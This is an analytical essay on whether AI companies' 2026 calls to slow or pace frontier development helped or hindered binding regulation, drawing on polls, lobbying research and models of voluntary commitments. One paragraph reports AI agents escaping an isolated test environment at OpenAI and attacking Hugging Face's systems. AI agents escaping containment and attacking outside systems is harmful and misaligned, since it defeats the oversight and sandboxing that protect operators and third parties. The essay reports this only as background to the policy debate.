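# Do AI companies' calls to slow down help or hinder binding rules on advanced AI?

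## What the companies have asked for, and how to judge the effect

The few companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models are called frontier developers, and the best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In 2026 the chief executives of these three companies, and more than a thousand employees of the leading companies, publicly asked for AI development to slow down or for governments to gain the means to slow it. Some spoke of a *pause*, a halt to developing more capable AI for a set time or until stated conditions hold. By the autumn most had settled on *pacing*, which means deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities advance, without necessarily stopping.

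Binding rules on advanced AI are laws or regulations that a public authority can enforce with penalties. People who want such rules disagree about whether AI companies' calls to slow down help bring them about. On one view, a warning from the people who build a technology is about the best evidence legislators could have that it needs regulating. On another, the companies will satisfy public worry with voluntary commitments, which no authority can enforce, and the laws will come late or never. Judging between these views requires knowing what the companies asked for, and they asked for several things.

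### The calls, June to November 2026

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, opened the series on June 4 with *When AI builds itself*, a post by Marina Favaro and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. Much of the post reports how far the company's models now do its own research and programming. In May, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged. Favaro and Clark argued from such figures that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own successors, could arrive sooner than most institutions are ready for. They asked only that the world have the *option* to slow or temporarily pause frontier development, and they expected Anthropic to use that option if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. They thought a pause by one developer alone would change who leads the race and little else. A credible pause, they said, would need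 several well-funded laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions, after agreeing what triggers the pause, what lifts it and who adjudicates. It would also need a way to check training runs, which are much easier to hide than missile silos. Favaro and Clark promised research and meetings on these problems but proposed no law. Clark told Axios that he wanted to "socialize the concept" and give people a sense of what was coming (*Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors*, 2026).

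Later that month Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a different request. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he argued that transparency laws, which require developers to disclose their safety procedures and tests, were no longer enough. Anthropic had supported such laws in California, New York and Illinois. He now wanted AI regulated much as the US Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft safety. Models above a threshold of computing power would have to undergo testing by a qualified third party for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that speeds up the other three. The government could block the release of a model that presented unacceptable risks. Amodei set no limit on how fast companies could improve their models, so a developer whose models passed could continue at full speed. He also wanted a coalition of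 democracies that would share chips and safety standards and deny the chips to adversaries.

By mid-July, Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had each published a detailed case for regulating frontier AI, all within five weeks, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

Also in July, about 1,200 AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) escaped an isolated test environment at OpenAI, and hundreds of them attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as the law firm Holland & Knight recounted in *AI Pacing Agreements*. This incident is the background to everything the companies wrote afterwards. Anthropic disclosed similar but less severe incidents of its own.

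On July 28 employees of the leading companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. It had 1,134 signatures at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and 1,324 by the time the programmer and blogger Willison wrote about it. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. The AI newsletter writer thezvi, who reprinted the full text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, stressed that it asks for mechanisms to be prepared and does not call for a change of speed now. This let people with different opinions sign. Dean Ball of OpenAI signed without knowing whether or when a slowdown would be necessary, while his colleague Leo Gao signed believing that survival depends on coordinating one. Amodei and the chief scientists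 of OpenAI and Meta also signed, and Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter as companies. Thezvi passed on a rough count, using staff numbers from LinkedIn, that put the signatories at 9.8% of Anthropic's workforce, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's.

OpenAI turned to legislation on September 9. The fullest account of its essay here comes from a partisan newsletter that regards the whole affair as an attempt at regulatory capture, Malone News' *What the AI Panic Is Actually About*. According to that account Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, called for mandatory national safety regulation and endorsed four bills then pending in California. He gave the essay the title *The AI Policy Window Is Open. We Need to Act.*

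The best-known call came three days later, when Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. He gave two reasons: AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer, and the July agents had behaved in a way that a more capable group might turn into a catastrophe within 6 to 12 months. He said that pacing does not mean halting training, and he set out three steps.

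The first step is to admit embedded evaluators, who are outside safety assessors with lasting, employee-like access to a company. Anthropic immediately committed to this, and Amodei asked governments to require it of the other companies. In the second step, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. Some of that coordination is legally difficult, and Amodei asked for an antitrust waiver to permit it, as the lawyer Miller (2026) noted in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*. The third step is coordination with authoritarian governments. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, in The New Indian Express, summarizes his proposal for China as four ascending levels, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause.

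Amodei called regulation of all US frontier companies the most effective method of pacing AI development, since it covers those unwilling to cooperate. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* quotes this passage in order to attack it. He added that laws take time and that companies should therefore set standards among themselves in parallel, in a passage reproduced in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. He presented these voluntary standards as a supplement to legislation, but he could not control whether politicians would treat them as a replacement.

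The endorsements came quickly but were more limited than the headlines implied. Altman agreed with the need to pace the frontier and promised that OpenAI would also take embedded evaluators. Elon Musk, whose company builds the Grok models, posted "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* pointed out that neither man endorsed the whole plan. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reported that Musk then qualified his support, saying research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Hassabis also expressed support, but OpenAI's promise to take evaluators, the plan's first step, was the only firm commitment from a rival in those days.

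By the end of November the requests had become firmer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlined legislation with five elements: pacing, embedded evaluators, risk assessments, testing and auditing, and limits on speed that would keep AI from taking over its own development entirely. The testing and auditing element would let the government block internal training as well as commercial release, according to a summary in Hot Air's hostile commentary, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026). Amodei also reported that embedded evaluators had begun work at Anthropic, and that the company had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He still considered a pause infeasible and undesirable.

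### Four requests that differ in who must act

Reporters often reduced these requests to a single demand. In Fortune, Nolan's *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* (2026) described the June post as urging an industrywide pause, though Favaro and Clark had asked only for the option of one. Scientific American stayed closer to the text, reporting that companies should be *ready* to slow down. CNN's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) likewise opened its coverage of the July letter with staff urging the government to slow AI development, and only later mentioned the tools they had requested. Most people learned of the calls through news coverage, so a survey of their reactions will partly measure how they reacted to the headlines.

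The texts contain four distinct requests. The simplest is for voluntary steps, which a company can start or abandon at any time. The second is for permission to coordinate. A court could treat an agreement among competitors to slow down as an agreement to restrict output, which the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, forbids. Holland & Knight found that existing legal exemptions offer only partial protection, and a contributor to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, considered a coordinated pause the form of safety cooperation most likely to raise antitrust concerns. A waiver would change the law without binding anyone, since companies could still choose not to agree. The third request, for national law, concerns binding rules most directly. The fourth is for an international agreement, which no legislature can secure alone because it needs the consent of at least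 one foreign government.

| Text | Voluntary steps | Permission to coordinate | National law | International agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *When AI builds itself* (June 4) | Conditional: Anthropic would slow if others verifiably did | – | – | Yes: the means to verify a slowdown |
| *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June) | – | – | Yes: mandatory tests, power to block release | In part: a coalition of democracies |
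| Employees' letter (July 28) | – | – | – | Yes: US support for pacing tools |
| OpenAI's essay (September 9) | – | – | Yes, and four California bills | – |
| *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 12) | Yes: embedded evaluators | Yes: antitrust waiver | Yes: rules for all US frontier companies | Yes: including China |
| *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 30) | Yes: delayed training, evaluators at work | Restates September | Yes: five principles | Restates September |

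*Requests about how companies develop and release frontier models. A dash means that the request is absent or marginal; the row on OpenAI's essay follows Malone News.*

Il Foglio's *The vices and virtues of the AI giants* (2026) separates the step in the September plan that Anthropic could take alone from the two that would also bind its competitors, a distinction that is useful for the rest of the table as well. Embedded evaluators require Anthropic to spend money and give up confidentiality and some freedom to manage. The promise to accept them is therefore a costly signal, believable because an insincere company would not make those sacrifices. Critics see self-interest in the two steps that would bind competitors, but any effective regulation of an industry would do the same. The distinction does not show which of the companies' requests would make good law.

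The employees' letter, which has the most signatories of these calls, contains no request for a domestic statute, so a legislator could honour it in full by funding research and diplomacy. Overlapping groups of people produced the June essay and the letter within two months of each other, yet a government could grant the requests in either one and refuse those in the other. Amodei, in his essays from June onwards, and OpenAI, in its September essay, asked for more than voluntary measures, though whether they meant it or lobbied for it is a separate question.

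### From public concern to an enforceable law

Public concern leads to a law through several steps, and a call to slow down can affect each one differently. The first step is the concern itself, the belief that AI may do harm. A call helps here if it persuades people who had not thought about the risks, but hinders if they dismiss it as advertising and come to doubt the risks too.

Concern has little political effect without salience, the weight that voters and politicians give an issue compared with others. Many people dislike something for years without letting it affect their vote. A warning from a chief executive might make AI a higher priority for them, but it might also lead them to drop the subject if they conclude that the companies are handling the problem.

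People then have to want a particular measure, and the companies have a view on which. Amodei wrote in June that hostility to data centres is largely an outlet for wider economic anxieties about AI, and that the challenge is to focus public concern on constructive solutions. If he is right, and his essays persuade someone who was fighting a data centre to support mandatory model testing instead, that counts as help by the standard of binding rules on advanced AI. The neighbours who wanted to stop the data centre would reasonably call it a diversion. The companies hinder binding rules at this step if people who would have demanded a law settle for less, such as a company's promise to admit evaluators. This effect, in which voluntary commitments reduce the pressure for binding rules, is called *substitution*. The prospect of a worldwide agreement could reduce that pressure too, if voters conclude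 that national legislation is pointless until China signs.

Companies can do a good deal directly at the next link, a bill. They can supply a draft, as Anthropic did along with Amodei's June essay, or endorse a measure that already has sponsors, as OpenAI did in California. They hinder if they steer sponsors towards a weaker text or make their support conditional on federal preemption, in which a national law overrides state laws on the same matter. According to thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei opposes broad preemption and regards his five principles as a minimum.

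The chain of effects ends in either a law with penalties or votes for candidates who would pass one. Neither a bill that dies in committee nor a voluntary accord signed at the White House counts as such an outcome, though both may be signs of progress.

A call to slow down can help at one step toward legislation and hinder at another. In a hypothetical case where a call raises by a fifth the chance that worried voters treat AI as a priority, but lowers by a fifth the chance that those voters insist on a law, the combined effect is 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96, slightly worse than no call. A poll that measured only the first change would make the call look successful, so even a solid finding about public attitudes cannot establish the effect on legislation.

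Some steps in the chain can also be skipped. An executive who convinces a committee chairman doesn't need public opinion to shift, and governments can restrict companies with powers they already hold. In June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to its two newest models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Fortune (2026) reports that the models were out of service for several weeks while the company complied with export controls. OpenAI had to delay the full rollout of another model. These restrictions on frontier AI were enforceable and required no new legislation.

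### Why it is hard to tell what the calls did

Several events within ten days in September could have changed public opinion on AI regulation. On the 3rd, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence, a term generally used for AI that exceeds human ability across most cognitive tasks. On the 8th, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and put the chance of AI causing human extinction within the decade at ten percent. The next day, a senior colleague, Evan Hubinger, publicly backed his warning, and OpenAI published its essay. Amodei published his on the 12th. A pollster who found more support for regulation in mid-September could not tell which of these events had caused it, or whether people were still reacting to the July attack.

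The effect of the companies' calls is no easier to isolate in July. On 13 July, more than 200 economists, AI researchers, executives and Nobel laureates released a statement on the economic effects of advanced AI. The law firm CMS (2026) described it as one of a series of warnings that included an encyclical by Pope Leo XIV. Jack Clark also signed the statement, so the summer's warnings cannot be neatly divided between companies and everyone else. Disputes over data centres continued throughout.

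A larger problem than close timing is that the companies were reacting to the same events as the public, and to the public itself. Amodei named the July incident as one of his two reasons for writing in September. In June he had attributed the opening for legislation partly to a "remarkable public backlash" against unregulated AI, and Lehane's title also presents the window as already open. If companies speak up when concern is rising, then concern, company statements and new bills will increase together even if the statements achieve nothing. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the newsletter writer Alberto similarly expected Amodei's essay to be well received because Coxon and the hacks had prepared people for it.

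Legislators' own explanations provide limited evidence of the companies' effect. In the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), the lead sponsors of three state laws on frontier AI called the agents' recent behaviour a warning shot and linked the urgency of the question to it. They wrote on September 3, before OpenAI's and Amodei's essays, which is decent evidence that they had reasons for urgency apart from the September calls. It is weaker evidence about legislators who had not already passed a law on the subject, the ones whose minds a company might change.

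A fair assessment of the 2026 calls would first specify what the companies would otherwise have done. They might have kept silent, lobbied against regulation, or asked only for a national law. The calls could easily look helpful compared with open opposition and harmful compared with asking only for a law. Some of the disagreement between their defenders and critics comes from assuming different alternatives without saying so.

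Experiments can provide much of the evidence on the early links. Researchers would randomly assign people to read a call to slow down, the same message from a speaker with no stake in the industry, an account of the July incident alone, or nothing about AI. Separate groups would see each of the four requests, because a promise of embedded evaluators and a demand for mandatory testing may well move opinion in opposite directions. The researchers would then ask participants about a named bill with penalties, how it ranks against other issues, and whether a voluntary commitment would be enough instead. Asking whether they approve of "regulation" in general would be too vague, since people who want a treaty and people who want a licensing agency would both say yes.

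No experiment of that kind covers what happens in legislative committees. For bills, one would compare similar measures that faced the same incidents but differed in whether companies had backed them, such as the four California bills that OpenAI endorsed and others that it did not. A company may endorse a bill that it expects to pass anyway, or one that its lobbyists have already weakened, so the text of each bill before and after the endorsement matters as much as whether it passed. Past cases in which other industries asked for rules or offered promises add evidence about outcomes that took years to appear. It is too early to see such outcomes from the 2026 calls. Amodei reckons that Congress can take several years to act, and he published his second essay on pacing less than six months after the June post. A bill's failure by then is weak evidence that the calls did harm, and the calls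 did very little to help any bill that was already well advanced in May.

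## Whether insiders' warnings raise public support for rules

The case that the calls help is that listeners should give a warning more weight when it comes from an AI company's chief executive than when it comes from a critic of the industry. An executive who describes his own product as dangerous puts sales, investment and freedom from regulation at risk, while a critic loses nothing by saying the same. Reporters cover the executive's warning because it is unusual, the coverage makes more voters care about AI, and lobbyists then find it harder to win legislators over in private. The coverage is the easiest of these steps to document, and the extra credibility is the hardest.

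### What makes an insider credible

How much a warning persuades a listener depends on how much more likely she thinks the speaker is to give it if the danger is real. In a made-up example, a voter puts the chance that advanced AI is seriously dangerous at 20%. She expects a long-standing critic to warn her with 95% probability if the danger is real and 80% if it is not, so the critic's warning raises her estimate only to about 23%. She expects a chief executive to warn her with 30% probability if the danger is real and 5% if it is not. Because his warning is six times as likely if the danger is real, it raises her estimate to 60%. But if she decides that talk of danger makes a product sound powerful, and that he would have warned her with 25% probability even if AI were harmless, his warning raises her estimate only to about 23%, the same as the critic's.

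Voters' low opinion of AI companies makes that second calculation plausible. In a July 2023 YouGov poll of 1,001 voters for the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours caution, 82% said they did not trust technology executives to regulate AI (Axios, *Exclusive poll*, 2023). Gallup (2026) reported that Americans' trust in businesses to use AI responsibly had declined. But people who already think the companies are reckless may readily believe their warnings and still not want them to supervise themselves, which is about the most favourable combination of views for binding rules.

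A YouGov (2026) poll of May 29 to June 1 presented statements adapted from public figures without naming them. In the poll, 54% agreed with Altman's remark that AI will change jobs as earlier technologies did. Only 22% agreed with the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky that everyone on Earth will die if anybody builds superintelligence, and 50% disagreed. Measuring how each man's reputation affects agreement would require a second group that saw the names.

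In April 2023, one version of a YouGov question about pausing AI development said that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed a letter asking for a pause, and quoted their fear of "profound risks to society and humanity". This wording told respondents who wanted a pause, how many of them there were and why, so nobody could attribute the support it attracted to the signatories' identity alone.

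### Employees who resign

Unlike Amodei and Altman, who can give warnings and keep their posts and shares, Jacob Coxon resigned as a researcher at Anthropic on September 8, and NDTV reported that he left before his equity in the company had vested. These losses are evidence that he believes his warning, but much weaker evidence that he is right, because his estimate of a 10% chance of extinction within the decade is a personal judgement that a sincere person can get badly wrong.

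Evan Hubinger, who backed Coxon's warning while still working at Anthropic, falls between the two. He put the chance of such an event within the next decade at more than 10%, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. He risked some standing with his employer but kept his salary, and a reader could count his freedom to speak in Anthropic's favour.

A messenger who resigns also loses influence. A chief executive can give evaluators access, lend staff to draft a bill or withdraw support from one, while Coxon can no longer argue against a decision from inside. But he also has no lobbyists who might be working to weaken the law he appears to want. Former employees are also free to choose their subject. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 because he thought the company was behaving irresponsibly, told Reuters in October that the fear of falling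 behind China was an important concern but not top of mind for most Americans, "nor should it be" (*Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously*). He thought the threats to jobs, health and safety were more pressing.

The September polls described below can't separate these messengers, since the interviews began after both Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay.

### How attention weakens lobbyists

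News of the companies' calls reached the public. In a four-day Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 US adults that ended on September 20, 69% said they had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown and more oversight, The Straits Times reported. People tend to overstate how closely they follow the news, but even half that share would be a large audience for an argument about AI policy.

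The best-known account of why such attention should matter is the political scientist Pepper Culpepper's *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011). In its closing chapter, *Business Power and Democratic Politics* (2012), he concluded that "business power goes down as political salience goes up". Culpepper studied the rules on corporate control, which affect how easily outsiders can take over a company, in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. Most voters never think about these rules, so legislators gain little by mastering them and tend to defer to the managers who have. Culpepper attributed the managers' success to this deference and to their superior lobbying capacity, and he thought campaign donations mattered less. He called this *quiet politics* and contrasted it with the noisy politics of executive pay, which angers voters.

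Evidence from the United States supports the same conclusion. Mark Smith examined well over 2,000 issues on which the US Chamber of Commerce, a very large lobbying group, had taken a position. According to American Affairs, the Chamber tended to lose unless the public agreed with it. Issues that unite American businesses are often prominent, which gives politicians an electoral reason to resist business lobbying.

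If this account holds for AI, a company that wanted to write its own rules would do best to keep the public uninterested. Anthropic and OpenAI have instead attracted public attention and made their own lobbyists' work harder. This effect depends little on whether they intended it, so the argument has some force even for people who think the essays are insincere.

However, public attention weakens only the side that lacks public support, so it doesn't weaken a company that wants the same law as voters. The attention also has to last. *Quiet politics* (2011), a discussion of Culpepper's book, describes noisy issues as ones that hold the significant and sustained interest of large numbers of voters, so a week of headlines may not be enough. Voters may also insist on a law about AI but take no interest in the computing threshold above which it applies or the qualifications of the testers, which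 are the kinds of clauses where companies have the most expertise. Culpepper (2021), in *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times*, judged that lobbying on issues that get little public attention was still thriving despite a decade of noisy, populist politics.

### Opinion before and after the calls

If the calls persuaded many people, answers to the same poll questions should have shifted after June 4, July 28 or September 12. Pollsters have most often asked whether AI is moving too fast. Fox News' *Too Fast, Too Unchecked?* (2026) reported that about 60% of voters said so in January. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reported 63% in February, and YouGov (2026) found 71% in early May. Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reported that a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre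 NORC found 64% in October, after Amodei's September essay and the calls before it.

| Poll | Date (2026) | Subject of the question | Too fast | About right | Too slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, 1,005 registered voters | January 23–26 | Use of AI in the US | about 60% | about 30% | 6% |
| Pew Research Center, US adults | February 17–23 | How AI is advancing | 63% | 19% | 2% |
| YouGov, Americans | May 9–11 | Pace of AI development | 71% | 27% | 2% |
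| YouGov, Americans | May 29–June 1 | How AI is advancing | 65% | 22% | 1% |
| AP-NORC, US adults, in the Los Angeles Times | Published October 8 | AI's development | 64% | 27% | 8% |

*Pew Research Center also recorded 16% who were not sure.*

There is no sign of a large rise in the "too fast" share. Among people who gave an opinion, it was 75% in Pew Research Center's poll, 74% in YouGov's later one and 65% in AP-NORC's. These differences are not good evidence of a fall, because pollsters recruit and weight their samples differently.

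In early May, 77% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans told YouGov that AI was moving too fast. In the later AP-NORC poll, the share was still about three-quarters among Democrats but only about half among Republicans. A general difference between the pollsters' methods would probably have shifted both parties' figures. Between the polls, President Trump opposed a slowdown and called the warnings a hoax, so one possible explanation is that the calls to slow down made the issue more prominent and Republicans then followed his lead. But two polls are limited evidence, and the pollsters may classify independents who lean towards a party differently. If the explanation is right, noisy politics has a drawback that Culpepper's one-sentence summary omits, which is that a party leader can draw his voters away from a view they had shared with the rest of the public.

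Repeated questions from a single pollster are better evidence. Pew Research Center (2026) has asked since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more excited or more concerned. The share who were "more concerned than excited" was 38% in December 2022, 52% in the summer of 2023, 50% in June 2025 and 52% on June 22–28, 2026, more than two weeks after Anthropic's first post. Nearly all of the increase came in the first half of 2023, when AI researchers and executives issued their first well-publicized warnings, but millions of people were also trying ChatGPT for the first time.

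The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania interviewed 1,330 adults between February 17 and March 20, and 1,320 between June 16 and July 19. Because 1,241 people took part both times, its surveys are unusually good at detecting change. The share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI went from 65% to 68%, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a difference that could easily be chance (the 95% confidence interval runs from −2 to +7 points). The share who reported having heard at least a moderate amount about AI did not rise either; it was 78% in the spring and 76% in the summer. Opposition to local data centres rose by 12 points between the same two surveys, so they could detect a real shift, but they found none of that size in support for regulation or awareness of AI after Anthropic's June post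 and essay.

The only evidence for the weeks between the employees' letter and Amodei's September essay is one Reuters/Ipsos poll. By September 20, 39% of Americans said AI was having a negative impact on society, compared with 36% in August. This was the highest share since the question was first asked in March, but the poll of 1,277 people has a margin of error of about three points, so there may have been a small increase or none. Reuters and Ipsos then surveyed 3,526 registered voters over six days ending on October 5, and 62% said AI could get out of control and risk the future of humankind. Reuters reported that this was roughly the same share as in August 2025, so fear of losing control had barely changed after a year of warnings from inside the industry and the July attack. Over the same period, opposition to letting AI choose the target of a military strike grew from 49% to 57%.

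Public support for rules was already high before any company called for a slowdown in 2026. According to Quinnipiac University (2026), 69% of adults said in April 2025 that the government was not doing enough to regulate AI, and the share had risen to 74% by March 2026. In the 2023 poll for the AI Policy Institute, 72% already wanted to slow AI development and 8% wanted to speed it up. Executives moved towards the majority's view three years later. Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI* reported that Jack Clark, who would co-write Anthropic's June 2026 post, commented at the time of the poll that ordinary people were much more cautious than elites.

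The more recent questions about a slowdown do not continue that series. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll of September 20, 55% said slowing AI development would be good, 13% said it would be bad, and the rest were unsure or did not answer. A forced choice between slower and faster discourages such non-answers. On September 13–15, immediately after Amodei's essay, the research firm Public First asked more than 2,000 people in each of six countries to choose between pausing and continuing work on more powerful AI. Between 45% and 51% in each country chose the pause, according to IRTAFAX's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), a Ukrainian report on the poll. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that very few of the 2,051 Americans interviewed on September 16–18 wanted AI development to stop completely. Most preferred to slow it down, and they doubted that companies would manage AI responsibly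 by themselves. Their preference on speed is close to the companies' own position.

### A place among voters' priorities

Around two-thirds of Americans were already worried, so the warnings had little room to increase agreement but a lot of room to make the issue a higher priority. The Argument, an online magazine, polled 3,008 registered voters between May 29 and June 3, just before the first call. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported that about 27% thought human extinction because of AI was likely, but only 6% named AI among their two most important issues. One voter in four thought extinction was likely but did not name AI, which is more than nine in ten of those who thought it likely.

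Even so, AI was rising among voters' priorities. Blue Rose Research (2026) surveyed 8,559 people on January 22–25 and found that AI ranked 29th of 39 issues in importance but had gained more over the previous year than any other. It would therefore probably have risen further in the summer without the companies' calls. By October, Reuters was describing it as a significant campaign issue. Repeating The Argument's question with the same wording and sample would give better evidence of the calls' effect than another poll on whether AI is moving too fast.

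What insiders warn about may matter as much as the fact that they warn. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about extinction have failed to mobilize people in a lasting way. They suggest this is because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and see no connection to their own lives. Citing a test of messages on 1,063 respondents, they say public concern rises more when a message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. The researchers work for advocacy and policy organizations, so they have an interest in what persuades people, though that interest also gives them reason to get the answer right. If they are right, Amodei's warnings about runaway AI research are a poor way to raise salience, and the July agents' attack on a company people could name probably did more.

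### Whether talk of catastrophe crowds out present harms

Some critics accept that the warnings attract attention but object to where that attention goes. In 2023 the editors of the journal *Nature* asked people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* quotes this editorial and responds to it. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that a UK House of Lords committee later said exaggerated fears for human existence must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, including cyberattacks and material depicting child sexual exploitation. The paper adds that a focus on existential risk suits wealthy parties in the global North, whose investments already do harm elsewhere.

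The objection is strongest when it concerns who defines the problem. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research centre critical of the industry, told Vox in 2023 that OpenAI always qualified its requests for regulation. It wanted rules for artificial general intelligence, or for models above some threshold, which excluded everything it already sold. On this view, an executive who warns of catastrophe benefits both by looking responsible and by directing legislators towards products that do not exist yet. Her point also concerns quiet politics, since few voters will read the definition that contains the qualifier. The argument is broader in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), which cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can leave a "visibility gap" around documented social, economic and environmental harms.

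Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether reading about AI's existential risks distracts people from its immediate harms. Their 2025 paper, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, reports three preregistered experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. One group read five headlines with opening paragraphs about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups' texts differed in content more than in tone. Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes,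 how likely those outcomes were and how large their impact would be.

The headlines about existential risk raised AI's perceived capability to cause existential catastrophes by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. They did not reduce concern about immediate harms. AI's perceived capability to cause those harms rose by 0.18 points in the first study, and a smaller rise in the third was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Every group rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones.

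In the second study, by contrast, participants who had read about existential risk rated the *impact* of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which narrowly missed statistical significance after correction (adjusted p = 0.051). The third and largest study found no such effect. Hoes and Gilardi call the results on impact mixed and conclude that they have no consistent evidence of distraction. Their reading is fair, and the results are good evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry about AI.

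The experiments only partly answer the objection. Participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and the samples were balanced for ideology and gender but not drawn at random. They rated harms but did not rank AI against other issues. Hoes and Gilardi varied the message but not the speaker, so their results don't show whether a warning from Amodei has the same effect as one from an unnamed scientist. More importantly, the experiments did not test what happens when stories about extinction replace stories about other harms. A newspaper that gives its front page to extinction has to drop another story, but participants who read five headlines on extinction did not miss five on bias as a result.

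Two years later, after hearing far more of these warnings, Americans still saw more risk in the nearer dangers. In an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll from October 2026, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, 65% of it eliminating many jobs and 33% of human extinction, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. The top answer also weakens the division between present and future dangers that the objection depends on, because hacking is both on the House of Lords committee's list of immediate problems and the first of the four dangers in Amodei's June proposal for mandatory tests.

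The public's other concerns fit Amodei's proposal less well. When Annenberg asked in the summer about six areas of life, people most often expected AI to harm privacy (69%), children's safety online (61%) and jobs (58%). Congress could enact everything Amodei requested in June without addressing any of the three. Voters can worry about both jobs and extinction, but a committee that uses its few AI hearings to discuss testing thresholds has none left for hiring software. Hoes and Gilardi's results do not address this trade-off, and *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* also treats regulatory attention, funding and expertise as open questions.

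Showing that the warnings displaced other bills would require finding measures on privacy, children or employment that were advancing before June and then lost hearings, staff or sponsors to frontier AI. Even then, timing alone would not prove that the warnings were the cause. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) makes a similar point about the claim that talk of existential risk brought hype and investment to AI, arguing that ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the talk. The paper grants that executives who resist regulation while recommending self-regulation could distract from current harms. By the autumn of 2026, Congress had little AI legislation to displace. It had agreed on no AI guardrails, and the House was in recess until November.

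## Whether voluntary promises take the place of law

People who want a law on AI may stop pressing for one if the companies promise to deal with the danger themselves. Amodei's September essay contained both a warning, which could create demand for binding rules, and a promise, which could satisfy some of that demand. Long before anyone applied the idea to AI, economists worked out when companies profit from making promises that take the place of a law.

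### The price of a concession

Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, modeled supporters of a law as weighing its benefits against the expense of campaigning for it. Citizens have to inform themselves, find allies and lobby before they can influence a legislature. Companies can act first and restrain themselves just enough that a law would no longer be worth campaigning for.

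Suppose a law is worth 10 to its supporters and organizing costs them 4. If the companies offer nothing, a successful campaign leaves the supporters 6 better off, so they campaign. If the companies make a concession worth 6, a law would add only 4, which is what the campaign costs, so the supporters have no reason to campaign. If public anger then brings in volunteers and donations, and the cost of organizing drops to 1, the supporters will campaign for any improvement worth more than 1. The companies then have to concede 9 to prevent a campaign.

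A warning from an AI executive can have the same effect as the anger in this example. It may also convince people that the law is worth more than they thought, say 14, so that a promise would have to be worth 13 to them to stop them from campaigning. If they value the promise that comes with the warning at 13, the executive's essay has both raised the value needed to stop them and supplied it. If they value it at 5, a law would still add 9 and they would give up only 1 to campaign for it, so a campaign is more attractive than it was before the essay. The effect of a call to slow down therefore depends on how much its audience thinks the promise is worth.

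Maxwell and colleagues found that a greater threat of regulation, measured by membership of conservation groups, led firms to release less toxic waste. This supports the theory's claim that companies concede more when campaigning gets cheaper, but it is weaker support for the claim that these concessions prevent laws.

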